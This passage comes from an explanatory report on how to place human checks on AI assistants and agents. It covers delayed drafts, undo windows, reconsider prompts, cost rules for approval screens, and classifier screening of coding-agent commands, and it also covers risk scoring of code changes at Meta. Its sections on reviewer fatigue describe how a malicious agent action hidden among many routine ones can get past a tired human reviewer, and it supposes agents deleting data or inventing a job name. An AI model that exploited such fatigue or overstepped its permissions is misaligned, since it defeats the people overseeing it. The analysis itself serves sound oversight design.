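| Average total time | 43.6 min | 45.5 min | 45.4 min | 47.9 min |
| Flawed passages identified | 45% | 49% | 49% | 53% |
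| Share of essay copied from the AI | n/a | 47% | 27% | 25% |

Engage-to-Unlock did not help people find more faults. The catch rates in the table, calculated from the published results, are all close to half. Overall accuracy, which also counts the sound passages, ranged from 61.6% to 66.4%, with no reliable difference between groups. When people in the Engage-to-Unlock group did find a fault, they named its type correctly 90% of the time, compared with 78% in the chatbot group. But across all faults, including those people missed, the figures are 44% and 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

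The clearer benefit was speed. The Engage-to-Unlock group spent 4.8 minutes longer on the essay than the chatbot group, then judged the eight passages 4.8 minutes faster. Faster judging lowers *c*, the cost of a check in the earlier calculation, so checking is worthwhile more often. But it saved only about 36 seconds per passage, so it took all eight to make up for the extra writing time. Someone who wants one email and has one draft to check would probably lose time.

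Su and colleagues suggest that people who work out their own view first understand the material better and can check it faster later. The group without AI doesn't fit this explanation very well, because its members had to do all the thinking themselves but took 21.0 minutes to judge the passages, almost as long as the chatbot group. The group without AI had also spent less time on their essays than the Engage-to-Unlock group, so time spent with the sources may matter too.

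The comparison with the clock group is weaker than Su and colleagues intended. They recruited that group later, so its members may have differed from the others in ways that random assignment would have evened out. Also, 34 of its 94 members never got the text generator. Twelve finished before their scheduled time, eight were matched to someone who never unlocked it, and a fault stopped the timer for the other 14, whose unlock was due after 20 minutes. The Engage-to-Unlock group judged passages 2.9 minutes faster than the clock group, a statistically reliable difference, but these problems make it hard to attribute that difference to the writing requirement.

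Both delayed groups copied much less AI text than the chatbot group, which suggests that the writing requirement was not needed to reduce copying. The guidance mode may have contributed along with the delay, because the chatbot group never had it. In the Engage-to-Unlock group, 81% of requests used that mode, and fewer than half of the people who unlocked the text generator ever used it. An assistant that offered both modes from the start might have reduced copying without making anyone wait.

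### Slower answers

A simpler design makes the AI answer more slowly. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, tested whether waiting helps people judge an algorithm's advice. Park (2020), in *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, reports that when answers came more slowly, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. In interviews, people said they used the wait to think about the task and compare their own estimate with the algorithm's.

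Slowness can also make people think less of an algorithm. In *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) asked people to judge predictions about things like sports results, sales and employee absence. People consistently rated an algorithm's prediction as lower in quality when it arrived slowly. The research covered nine studies with 1,928 participants, according to Maastricht University's *A system's response time and its psychological consequences*. If users treat a delay as a sign of poor quality, they may reject good drafts along with bad ones.

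The difference may come from what people could do while they waited. Park's studies used simple visual tasks, so people could use the time to make their own estimate. People can't easily work out next quarter's sales in a few seconds, so the delay may have been one of the few clues they had. If so, a pause before an AI draft would help most when the user can form a view in that time, for example on whether to accept an invitation.

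Some people won't use a delay to work on their own ideas. In *Drag or Traction*, Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) watched six designers use an AI tool that displayed its ideas one word at a time. Four worked on their own ideas while they waited, but the other two just found the delay frustrating. One of those two had copied the AI's output word for word when it appeared at normal speed, and so needed the delay most. The study was small, and everyone tried the designs in the same order.

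Chen and Gero dropped a long delay from their chatbot experiment because it seemed excessive for a short exchange and might feel like a punishment. They kept a design that hid the answer and revealed it for 15 seconds at a time. Like the other five designs they tested on 24 people, it increased workload and the time people took. It also strengthened their sense that the writing was their own, though people can feel that way about text they haven't checked.

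### When thinking first helps and when it hurts

In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 60 people a health claim and asked for at least three ideas to support it. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the other half had to write three ideas of their own first. Those who wrote their own ideas first submitted an average of 5.6 ideas, compared with 3.9, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also felt more ownership of their ideas, which overlapped less with the AI's. They took about two minutes longer, 711 seconds compared with 575.

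The rules partly explain the smaller overlap, since everyone in the second group had written three ideas before the AI could influence them. Qin and colleagues also told people not to worry about whether their ideas were factual. The experiment therefore shows that thinking first can protect people's own ideas, but not that it helps them catch the AI's mistakes.

Having to think first can be a disadvantage when time is short. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to act as city council members and decide whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused, in return for the city dropping its lawsuits. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents and write an essay explaining their decision. They could use an AI chatbot for the first third of that time,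 the final third, all of it, or none of it. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and references to the documents, and lost points for errors.

| Average essay score | AI in the first third | AI throughout | AI in the final third | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the AI from the start did reliably better than those who got it at the end. With 30 minutes, those who got it at the end did better, but no two groups differed reliably. The evidence is strong that the effect of timing depends on the time available, but much weaker that early access harms the essay when people have enough time.

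Other results from the 30-minute task are more concerning. People who had the AI throughout remembered the main points of 2.0 documents, compared with 3.0 for people who had no AI, and correctly judged the trustworthiness of 34% of the documents, compared with 44%. Both differences were reliable, and judging trustworthiness is close to what a person needs to do when checking an AI draft. But Zhi and colleagues found no cases in testing where their chatbot misreported the documents, so we can't tell from the experiment how often people would have accepted false output.

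Among people given 30 minutes, those who got the AI at the end also wrote less one-sided essays than those who had no AI, and made about as many arguments. Some had argued only against the offer, then added points in its favor after asking the chatbot. An assistant that writes nothing until the user has a draft, then lists the best objections to it, might therefore be useful for a report or a difficult letter. If a reply has to go out in two minutes, holding back the AI's help would probably make it worse.

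### Undo windows and scheduled sending

An undo window, such as the few seconds Gmail gives senders to cancel a message, delays the effect of an accepted draft. Scheduled sending delays it until a time the sender chooses. Neither adds a step for good messages, so people should rarely stop a good one by mistake, but the delay gives them no reason to reread the message.

An undo window can only stop an error that the sender notices before it closes. Suppose an assistant writes 100 emails that each contain a mistake, and the senders accept them all. With invented numbers, they might notice the mistakes at these times:

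| When the sender notices | Emails |
|---|---|
| Within 10 seconds | 8 |
| Between 10 and 30 seconds | 4 |
| Between 30 seconds and an hour | 18 |
| Only when the recipient replies | 30 |
| Never | 40 |

A 10-second window would stop at most 8 of the 100, and a 30-second window would stop 12. Holding every email for an hour would stop 30. No delay would stop the next 30, because the recipient can't point out a mistake in an email that hasn't arrived. If 2 in 100 emails contain a mistake, the senders also wrote 4,900 good ones. Extending the window from 30 seconds to an hour would stop 18 more bad emails but hold up all the good ones.

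A short delay before a message goes out helps with mistakes the sender notices right after pressing send, such as a missing attachment or the wrong recipient. The sender may not notice a wrong date in an AI draft, because they may never have read the sentence that contains it. A longer delay helps with this only if the sender opens the message again. A mail program could ask senders to look again at scheduled AI drafts before they go out, which would make the delay more useful but add another prompt that people can dismiss.

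No field experiment appears to have measured how many faulty emails undo windows stop. The closest evidence comes from social media. In *From Facebook Regrets to Facebook Privacy Nudges*, Wang, Leon and colleagues tested a tool that delayed each post and showed users who would be able to see it. Users had ten seconds to edit or cancel, according to *Privacy Nudges for Social Media* (2021), 1cademy's summary of the three-week trial. The tool had no statistically reliable effect on what people posted, though it seemed to help some of them. With only 21 participants, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

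The researchers had also surveyed people about posts they regretted, and the answers suggest why ten seconds is often too short. Many people had posted while angry or excited, moods that can easily outlast a countdown. One woman uploaded a video of her daughter's first steps and accidentally included a private video. She found out the next day, when she saw the comments.

### Prompts to reconsider a message

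Software can look for problems in a message and ask the sender to reconsider, rather than waiting for the sender to notice them. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, tested this on Twitter for six weeks with 219,052 users. When users in the treatment half tried to post a reply that an algorithm classified as offensive, a prompt showed them the text and let them post, edit or delete it. The other half never saw the prompt. Before the experiment, human raters checked replies the algorithm had flagged and agreed with it on 95% of them.

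People posted 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, canceled 9% and revised 22%. In a sample of 100 revised replies, 37 were milder, 60 were just as offensive and 3 were worse. Some people had only replaced letters in a swear word with asterisks, and 23 of the 100 replies had no real change. So although people canceled or revised 31% of prompted replies, they canceled or made milder only about 17%.

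The effect on Twitter as a whole was smaller still. Users who saw prompts posted an average of 5.80 offensive replies, compared with 6.20 in the control group, a drop of 6.4%. One reason is that most offensive replies never led to a prompt, partly because Twitter showed each person at most two prompts a day. In the control group, only about two replies per user would have qualified for one. Prompted users did not post fewer replies overall, so the prompts don't seem to have discouraged ordinary conversation.

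People also got used to the prompt. They canceled 11% of replies the first time they saw it and a smaller share each time after that, even though most saw it only once or twice in six weeks. They deleted as many posts afterwards as the control group did, so there was no sign that the prompt had prevented hasty posts they would have regretted. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time.

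Only part of this applies to AI-written email. The people on Twitter had written the replies themselves and knew what was in them, so the prompt only had to make them reconsider the tone. Someone sending an AI draft may not know it contains a mistake, and "Do you want to review this?" doesn't show them where it is. The Twitter prompt also relied on an algorithm that was nearly always right. Software can detect an insult from the text alone, but it usually can't detect that an email gives the wrong day for a meeting.

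A mail program could still detect some warning signs, such as a date, price or promise that was not in the sender's instructions or the earlier messages. It could highlight that detail and prompt the sender to check it. When the InkSync editor gave similar warnings about edits that added new information, people stopped more of the wrong edits. Such prompts would have to stay rare, since even Twitter's became less effective after appearing a few times.

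### Withholding help at random

The control group in the Twitter experiment shows why random withholding is useful. Without that group, Twitter would have known only that people canceled or revised 31% of the replies after a prompt, which makes the prompt look far more effective than it was. Just as Twitter withheld the prompt from the control group, a company can randomly withhold the AI's help to find out how much people rely on it and what they gain from it.

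In Su and colleagues' study, people with an ordinary chatbot spent 23.3 minutes on the essay and people who wrote without AI spent 22.6, so the chatbot doesn't seem to have saved any time. A survey might have missed this, since many people would probably say a chatbot makes writing faster.

To measure reliance, researchers can have the software draft every message but hide some of the drafts at random. Users write those messages themselves, and the software saves the hidden drafts. Among the messages whose drafts were wrong, researchers can then compare what people sent when they saw the draft with what they sent when they didn't. Suppose 100 hidden drafts and 100 visible ones contain a wrong date. If people send a wrong date in 5 of the messages with hidden drafts and 60 of those with visible drafts, seeing the drafts caused about 55 errors that people wouldn't have made by themselves.

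The earlier food experiment allowed this kind of comparison because some people worked without the AI. On the questions the AI got wrong, they did far better than people who saw its suggestion immediately, so many in the second group could evidently have found the right answer by themselves. A catch rate alone doesn't measure how many of the people who missed an error would have got the answer right without help.

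Random withholding uses the errors that occur in ordinary work, so nobody has to plant any. It takes a lot of staff time, though. Suppose 50 employees each receive 40 drafts a day, and the software hides 1 in 20. Over 20 working days, they would handle 2,000 cases without a draft. If each takes three minutes longer to write by hand, the test adds 100 hours of work, or two hours per person.

Someone also has to find the errors, preferably without knowing which messages had AI help. Checking the 2,000 unassisted messages and 2,000 assisted ones, at two minutes each, would take another 133 hours. If 3% of the assisted messages and 2% of the others contained errors, a sample of this size would be barely large enough to distinguish the difference from chance. It would be almost useless for judging any one employee, who would have written 40 messages without help and probably made at most one or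 two errors in them.

People can also spoil the comparison by getting help elsewhere. Su and colleagues blocked copying between their writing tool and other windows, and Zhi and colleagues told participants not to use other tools. An employee who gets no draft from the assistant can open another chatbot, and that case will then be recorded as unassisted. The results may also depend on how rushed people are when the test runs. With 10 minutes for the council task, people with early AI access tended to do better than people with none, but with 30 minutes they tended to do worse. A company that ran its test in a quiet month could therefore underestimate how much the assistant helps before a deadline.

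Some features are too risky to withhold at random. Hiding an email draft delays the user by a few minutes, but removing a permission prompt could let an agent delete a database. A safer test would keep the existing protection for everyone and add the new friction point for a randomly chosen half of users.

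## How many checks to use and where to put them

Every check takes time, even on good proposals, which make up most of an assistant's work. Whether a check is worth that time depends on how often proposals are bad, how much harm a missed one does, and how many good proposals people reject while checking.

### A rule for one check

Adding a check pays if

*p* × *c* × *L* > *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *V*

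Here *p* is the chance that a proposal is bad, *c* is the added catch rate, and *L* is the loss avoided each time someone stops a bad proposal. On the other side, *t* is the cost of the time the check takes, *f* is the added false-rejection rate, and *V* is the value of a good proposal that someone turns down. (In the simpler calculation near the beginning, *c* stood for the cost of a check, which is now *t*.)

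Suppose an assistant drafts replies to customers, and 2% of the drafts contain a mistake that takes two hours to fix. A new approval screen takes 30 seconds per draft and raises the share of mistakes caught by 30 percentage points. It also leads people to reject 2 more of every 100 good drafts and spend five minutes rewriting each one. The screen saves 0.02 × 0.30 × 120, or 0.72 minutes per draft, and uses 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.02 × 5, or about 0.60 minutes, so it saves slightly more time than it uses.

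If the screen made people reject 10 more good drafts in every 100 instead of 2, the time lost would rise to 0.99 minutes, which is more than the screen saves, even though it would catch just as many mistakes. It would also lose more time than it saved if the assistant improved and only 1% of drafts were bad.

Permission prompts do badly by this rule when dangerous commands are rare. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and people spend 10 seconds on each prompt. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands overall. At that rate, people answer about 7,350 prompts for each dangerous command they stop, which takes about 20 hours. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts caught 5%, which raises the totals to 20,000 prompts and about 56 hours. These totals leave out the time people lose by refusing harmless commands. If they refused 3% of those and lost a minute each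 time, the 20 hours would become 24.

It is worth spending twenty hours to save a customer database, but not to save a folder that the user could restore in a minute. The number of hours per catch also depends heavily on how common dangerous commands are, which nobody knows precisely. If only one in 100,000 were dangerous, each catch would take about 2,000 hours.

Under the rule, a check's value is only what it adds to the protection already in place. Anthropic's testers would have added only about 0.6 percentage points to the catch rate of the company's automated classifier. If every command had to pass both the classifier and a person, each extra catch would take about 490 hours of human time.

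### Showing people only what a screen flags

People spend far less time reviewing commands if software picks out the suspicious ones first. The table assumes that 100 of 100,000 commands are dangerous, and that people stop 13.6% of the dangerous commands they see and spend 10 seconds on each prompt. It uses the error rates that Anthropic measured for its classifier's quick first pass and for both passes together.

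| People see | Prompts | Dangerous commands among them | Total time | Caught by people | Time per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every command | 100,000 | 100 | 278 hours | 14 | 20 hours |
| What the first pass flags | 8,585 | 93 | 24 hours | 13 | 1.9 hours |
| What both passes flag | 483 | 83 | 1.3 hours | 11 | 7 minutes |

With both passes, people catch about two fewer dangerous commands but save almost 277 hours. The other 17 dangerous commands never reach anyone. The figure of 17 is uncertain because the miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

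Most of the screening classifier's misses that Anthropic examined came from misjudging what the user had agreed to. Others may depend on information the classifier doesn't receive. For example, if an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. A user who remembers the request might catch either kind of mistake, but the classifier doesn't prompt them to check the actions it misses.

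The table also shows that many dangerous commands could get through if people can overrule the screen. Blocking everything that both passes flagged would stop 83 dangerous commands and about 400 harmless ones. If people could release blocked commands and were as careless as Anthropic's testers, only 11 of the 83 would stay blocked. People would probably be more careful when one in six prompts is dangerous. But participants in Yan's experiment approved nearly half of the unrequested actions that a model had referred to them. At that rate, about 38 of the 83 dangerous commands would go ahead.

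After a wrong block, Claude Code typically needs only one retry, so it makes sense to block first and involve a person only if the agent gets stuck. Cursor, whose code editor has a similar screening step, reports that about 7% of chats in this mode are interrupted at least once.

### Several checks along one task

In a long task, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking a hotel and editing an image. The participants usually compared the result with what they wanted (confirm), went back through the steps to find the first error (diagnose), told the agent how to fix it (correct), and waited while it repeated the work from there (redo).

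Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model for deciding when to ask for confirmation. Frequent checks take time, but they leave fewer steps to search and repeat after an error. The model assumes that once one step is wrong, every later step is wrong too.

Let T(*i*, *j*) be the expected time to finish the task correctly if the person has verified everything up to step *i* and the next check comes after step *j*. This time always includes the check itself. If all the steps since the last check are right, the person goes on to the rest of the task. If not, the total includes the time to find the first error, correct it, repeat the steps from there to *j*, and finish the task from the last correct step. When each kind of work takes the same time at every step, the formula is

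T(*i*, *j*) = confirm + P(*i*, *j*) × B(*j*) + Σ Q(*m*) × [(*m* − *i*) × diagnose + correct + (*j* − *m* + 1) × redo + B(*m* − 1)]

P(*i*, *j*) is the chance that steps *i* + 1 to *j* are all right. Q(*m*) is the chance that the first error is at step *m*, and the sum covers every step from *i* + 1 to *j*. B(*j*) is the shortest expected time from step *j* to the end over all choices of later checks, and is zero after the final check. A computer solves the formula backwards from the last step. The formula omits the agent's first run because it takes the same time wherever the checks are.

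#### Two steps, worked through

Suppose an agent does a two-step task and gets each step right 90% of the time. Each confirmation, diagnosis of a step and repeat of a step takes 1 unit of time. The example leaves out correction time because someone has to correct every error, no matter when it is found.

If the person has already verified the first step, only the last check remains, and it takes 1 unit. There is a 10% chance that the second step is wrong. Diagnosing and redoing it would then take 1 unit each, and the person would have to check it again. If *x* is the expected number of units from here, *x* = 1 + 0.1 × (2 + *x*), which gives 1.33.

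If the person checks only at the end, the expected cost *y* includes both places where the first error can be:

*y* = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 2 + *y*) + 0.09 × (2 + 1 + 1.33) = 1.88

An error in the first step takes one unit to find but means repeating both steps. An error in the second takes two units to find but only one to repeat. If the person checks after each step, the expected cost *z* is

*z* = 1 + 0.9 × 1.33 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + *z*) = 2.67

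Checking only at the end is therefore more efficient at 90% accuracy. At 50%, checking after each step is more efficient, as the same calculation gives 8.0 for that plan and 8.5 for one check at the end. The two plans are equally efficient when accuracy is about 62%.

Longer tasks follow the same pattern. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, the model placed a check after nearly every step when accuracy was 70% or lower, but only one, at the end, when accuracy was 99%. When a few middle steps were especially unreliable, it placed more of the checks there.

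#### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then asked 48 people to supervise a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person supervised each kind of task twice, once with a single check at the end and once with checks at points the model had chosen. The model's checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them.

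Nearly all of the saving came from errors early in the task, where the checks cut the time by about 29%. They cut it by about 2% when the error was in the middle and increased it by 4.5% when the error was late.

The 13.54% probably overstates the saving in ordinary use, because the comparison covered only tasks that contained an error. At the accuracy rates used to place the checks, about a third of tasks would have had no error, and the extra checks would only have added time to those. The experiment also didn't compare the model's schedule with other intermediate checks. In simulations, randomly placed checks did almost as well as the model's when their number was right. This suggests the number of checks matters more than their positions, at least when every step is about equally reliable.

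#### What happens when people miss the error

The model assumes that people read every check properly and always recognize an error. Even the eight people in the first study missed an error in 5 of their 40 trials, although in two of those the agent's choice of hotel was arguably acceptable.

The result of the two-step example depends on this assumption. If the person always notices a wrong first step at the end, but notices it at the middle check only a share *h* of the time, the total burden of checking after each step at 50% accuracy is 10 − 2*h*. A single check at the end has a burden of 8.5. Checking after each step is therefore better for a perfect reader, at 8.0, but worse once *h* falls below 75%. Most catch rates in the experiments on approval screens and diffs were below 75%.

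A missed error also does harm beyond the wasted time. The model treats every step before a confirmed check as correct. If a person approves a bad step too quickly, the search for the cause of a later problem will start in the wrong place.

### When more prompts make people less reliable

Adding prompts can also make people read each one less carefully. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a fixed number of requests, called the reviewer's capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further request, until it reaches 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would have a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 45th request.

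Turan applied this to 125 agent actions, of which 83 were dangerous enough to need approval or a block. An automated guard scored each action and sent those above a chosen threshold to the simulated reviewer. If the guard sent too few, it let dangerous actions through without review, but if it sent too many, harmless requests used up attention that the reviewer needed later.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the guard sent everything |
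|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, asking about everything was less safe than asking about roughly two-thirds of the actions. An attacker could exploit this by hiding a malicious action among routine ones. When the guard sent most routine actions to the reviewer, 50 routine actions were enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. When the guard sent only about a quarter of them, the attack failed until there were about 100 routine actions.

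This is a model, not a human experiment. Turan chose how quickly the reviewer tires, and the result largely follows from that choice. The reviewer also starts out perfect and never recovers with rest. Two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work, so a company can't use the best shares in the table to decide how many prompts to show.

It is still plausible that people scrutinize prompts more closely when they see fewer of them. Anthropic's testers did much worse after 50 prompts, although that could have other explanations. But in Yan's experiment, people who answered 10 prompts caught no more unrequested actions than people who answered 18, so a small reduction may make no difference.

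If attention does run out like this, a trivial prompt wastes more time than it takes to answer. Suppose a reviewer is already past capacity, and there is a 1% chance that a later request today would cause 50 hours of damage if missed. One more trivial prompt lowers the chance of catching it by two percentage points, which adds an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.01 × 50 hours, or 36 seconds. That is more than three times the 10 seconds spent answering the prompt. A check that would otherwise save slightly more time than it takes may therefore not be worth adding to a busy day.

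### Approving a plan and approving an action

Zhou and colleagues suggest that early errors often come from a poorly communicated goal, so the plan is a natural place for a check. Users of Claude Code seem to take plans more seriously than individual permission requests. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of the permission requests.

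One explanation is that people examine plans more closely. Plans appear less often than permission prompts, so users should get used to them more slowly. Plans also describe the work in ordinary language, so a person who doesn't understand a shell command can still notice that the agent plans to rewrite the wrong part of a program. And users see the plan before they have invested time in the result.

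Another possible explanation is that a plan gives people more to disagree with. If users objected to each decision 3% of the time, and independently, they would object to at least one decision in 39% of plans with 16 decisions. The difference could therefore arise even if users read each decision no more closely. Many objections may also be matters of taste, such as wanting a different library or a smaller change. Users can also reject a plan simply to add an instruction.

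Both explanations probably contribute. The 39% figure shows that many users don't approve plans automatically, but we can't tell what share of the bad plans they caught, because Anthropic doesn't report how many plans were bad or which ones users rejected. Planting the same faults in plans and in individual actions would give a fairer comparison. Ghosh and colleagues didn't do this in their experiment.

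Rejecting a plan can be useful even if the plan contains no mistake. If the user wanted something else, finding out before the work starts saves both the user and the agent time. But a plan can't show commands the agent adds later, and agents often depart from their plans. Approving the plan is therefore a reasonable substitute for many small approvals of reversible work, but a poor substitute for a separate check before the agent deletes data or sends something outside the company.

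### Sorting by reversibility and stakes

The rule depends on how much would be lost if an action is wrong, as well as how likely it is to be wrong. A check may be worthwhile for a very unlikely error if the loss would be huge, and may be unnecessary even for frequent errors if the user can easily undo them. Zhou and colleagues count only time in their model, but they suggest adding mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

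Few actions may need such a check. Cosmic, a software company, cites research in which only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions would need about eight checks. A person who spent two minutes on each check would finish in about 16 minutes. Spending 10 seconds on each of the 1,000 actions would take nearly three hours.

Reversibility alone isn't enough to sort actions by, because it doesn't measure how much harm a mistake could do. Sending a thank-you note is irreversible, but a mistake in one rarely does much harm. Engineers can reverse a faulty change to a payment system within minutes, but customers may already have paid the wrong amount. The table shows how a team could combine reversibility and potential harm, following the rule above.

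| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to reverse | Let the assistant act and show the changes afterwards (editing a draft) | Run tests, release gradually and watch for errors (changing a live price calculation) |
| Hard to reverse | Allow a short time to cancel (sending a routine email) | Show the consequences and require a careful decision, perhaps from a second person (deleting customer records) |

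Someone still has to decide which actions belong in which category, and people disagree about this. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones did, but a company would probably have to set its own boundaries instead of relying on a standard list.

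The boundary can also depend on the situation. A deleted file is easy to restore if Git has recorded it but may be impossible to restore otherwise, and a fixed list of dangerous commands would miss this difference. Anthropic's classifier now receives the project's current Git status before it evaluates a command that could discard uncommitted work.

### How Meta scores the risk of code changes

Meta has used risk scores to decide which code changes need more attention. It used to freeze large parts of its code during busy periods such as Black Friday, when a failure would affect many users and fewer engineers were available. Experts chose which folders to freeze, which also held back harmless changes, such as a new comment in an important file. Meta later trained models on past incidents to estimate how likely each change was to cause a serious incident.

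*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) tested these models on past changes. The simpler one used facts such as how many files a change touched and how experienced its author was. The best one was a language model that read the change itself. The last column is calculated from the language model's reported advantage over the simpler model.

| Riskiest changes held back | Serious incidents among them, simpler model | Serious incidents among them, language model |
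|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 89% |

Changes that the language model ranked in the riskiest 10% were between six and seven times as likely to cause a serious incident as changes in the other 90%. By the rule, checking one of them is worth six to seven times as much, other things being equal. But more than half of the incidents came from the 90% that would have gone ahead without a check.

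Delaying a change doesn't fix it. Authors could reduce the risk, ask a manager for an exception, or wait until the freeze ended. A faulty change that goes out unaltered on Monday can cause the same failure as on Saturday, though more engineers will be available to fix it.

Meta (2025) reports that, during one sensitive period in 2024, risk scores let it release more than 10,000 changes that a full freeze would have blocked, with minimal effect on its services.

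*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a case study at Amazon's streaming service Prime Video, reports much better sorting of bad changes from good ones. Prime Video's freezes had blocked every change, though only about 5% of changes caused incidents. A new model flagged 78.8% of the bad changes, and 92.6% of the changes it flagged were bad. If those figures hold when 5% of changes are bad, the model would hold back about 43 of every 1,000 changes and miss about 11 of the 50 bad ones. Meta's model had to hold back half of all changes to catch a similar share of the bad ones. The gap is so large that the two tests may not be comparable. The companies count different kinds of incident, and the mix of good and bad changes in a test affects the results.

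#### A randomized trial on the riskiest changes

These tests measure how well software sorts changes, not whether people then find the faults. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, came closer to measuring whether people find them. It reports a five-week randomized trial at Meta that covered 15,794 changes in the riskiest 5%. For about half of these changes, the software assigned an extra reviewer and warned authors who tried to release the change without resolving the risk. Authors could bypass the warning by giving a brief reason.

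Authors abandoned 13% more of these changes than in the control group, and 9.6% more of the changes ended with a score below the high-risk threshold. Both figures are relative increases, not percentage points. Reviewers wrote 6% more comments, but there was no reliable increase in rejections. The time from publishing a change to releasing it rose by only 0.45%.

The result is encouraging because the friction added little work and affected few changes, but Paraspatki and colleagues did not measure whether it prevented incidents. Some of the abandoned changes may have been good, so the extra check may also have increased false rejections. Developers could also clear the warning by getting the score below the threshold, and some may have done so without making their code safer. Reviewers spent only about 1% more time looking at the changes, which doesn't suggest much closer reading.

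#### Releasing low-risk changes without human review

Meta also uses the score to remove checks. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that releases some code changes without human review. Changes written by people or by AI normally need a low risk score and must pass a review by a language model, among other tests. Mechanical edits that follow a fixed rule can skip the score and the model's review if Meta has already approved the rule. By default, only the safest 5% of changes written by people can qualify, but the limit rises to 50% for certain automated tools with a clean 60-day record. Some code, including code covered by US financial reporting law, always needs human review. Approved changes from automated tools wait for a set time before release so that a person can reject them.

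The system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and released more than 331,000. The changes it reviewed caused incidents a fiftieth as often as other changes, and engineers later reversed them a third as often. But the system deliberately picks changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, so these rates don't show that skipping human review was harmless. Experts examined the incidents and judged that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. This is more direct evidence, but it is hard to judge fairly afterwards what a reviewer would have noticed. Meta could test whether skipping human review is harmless by sending a random share of the qualifying changes to human reviewers and comparing how often the two groups cause incidents.
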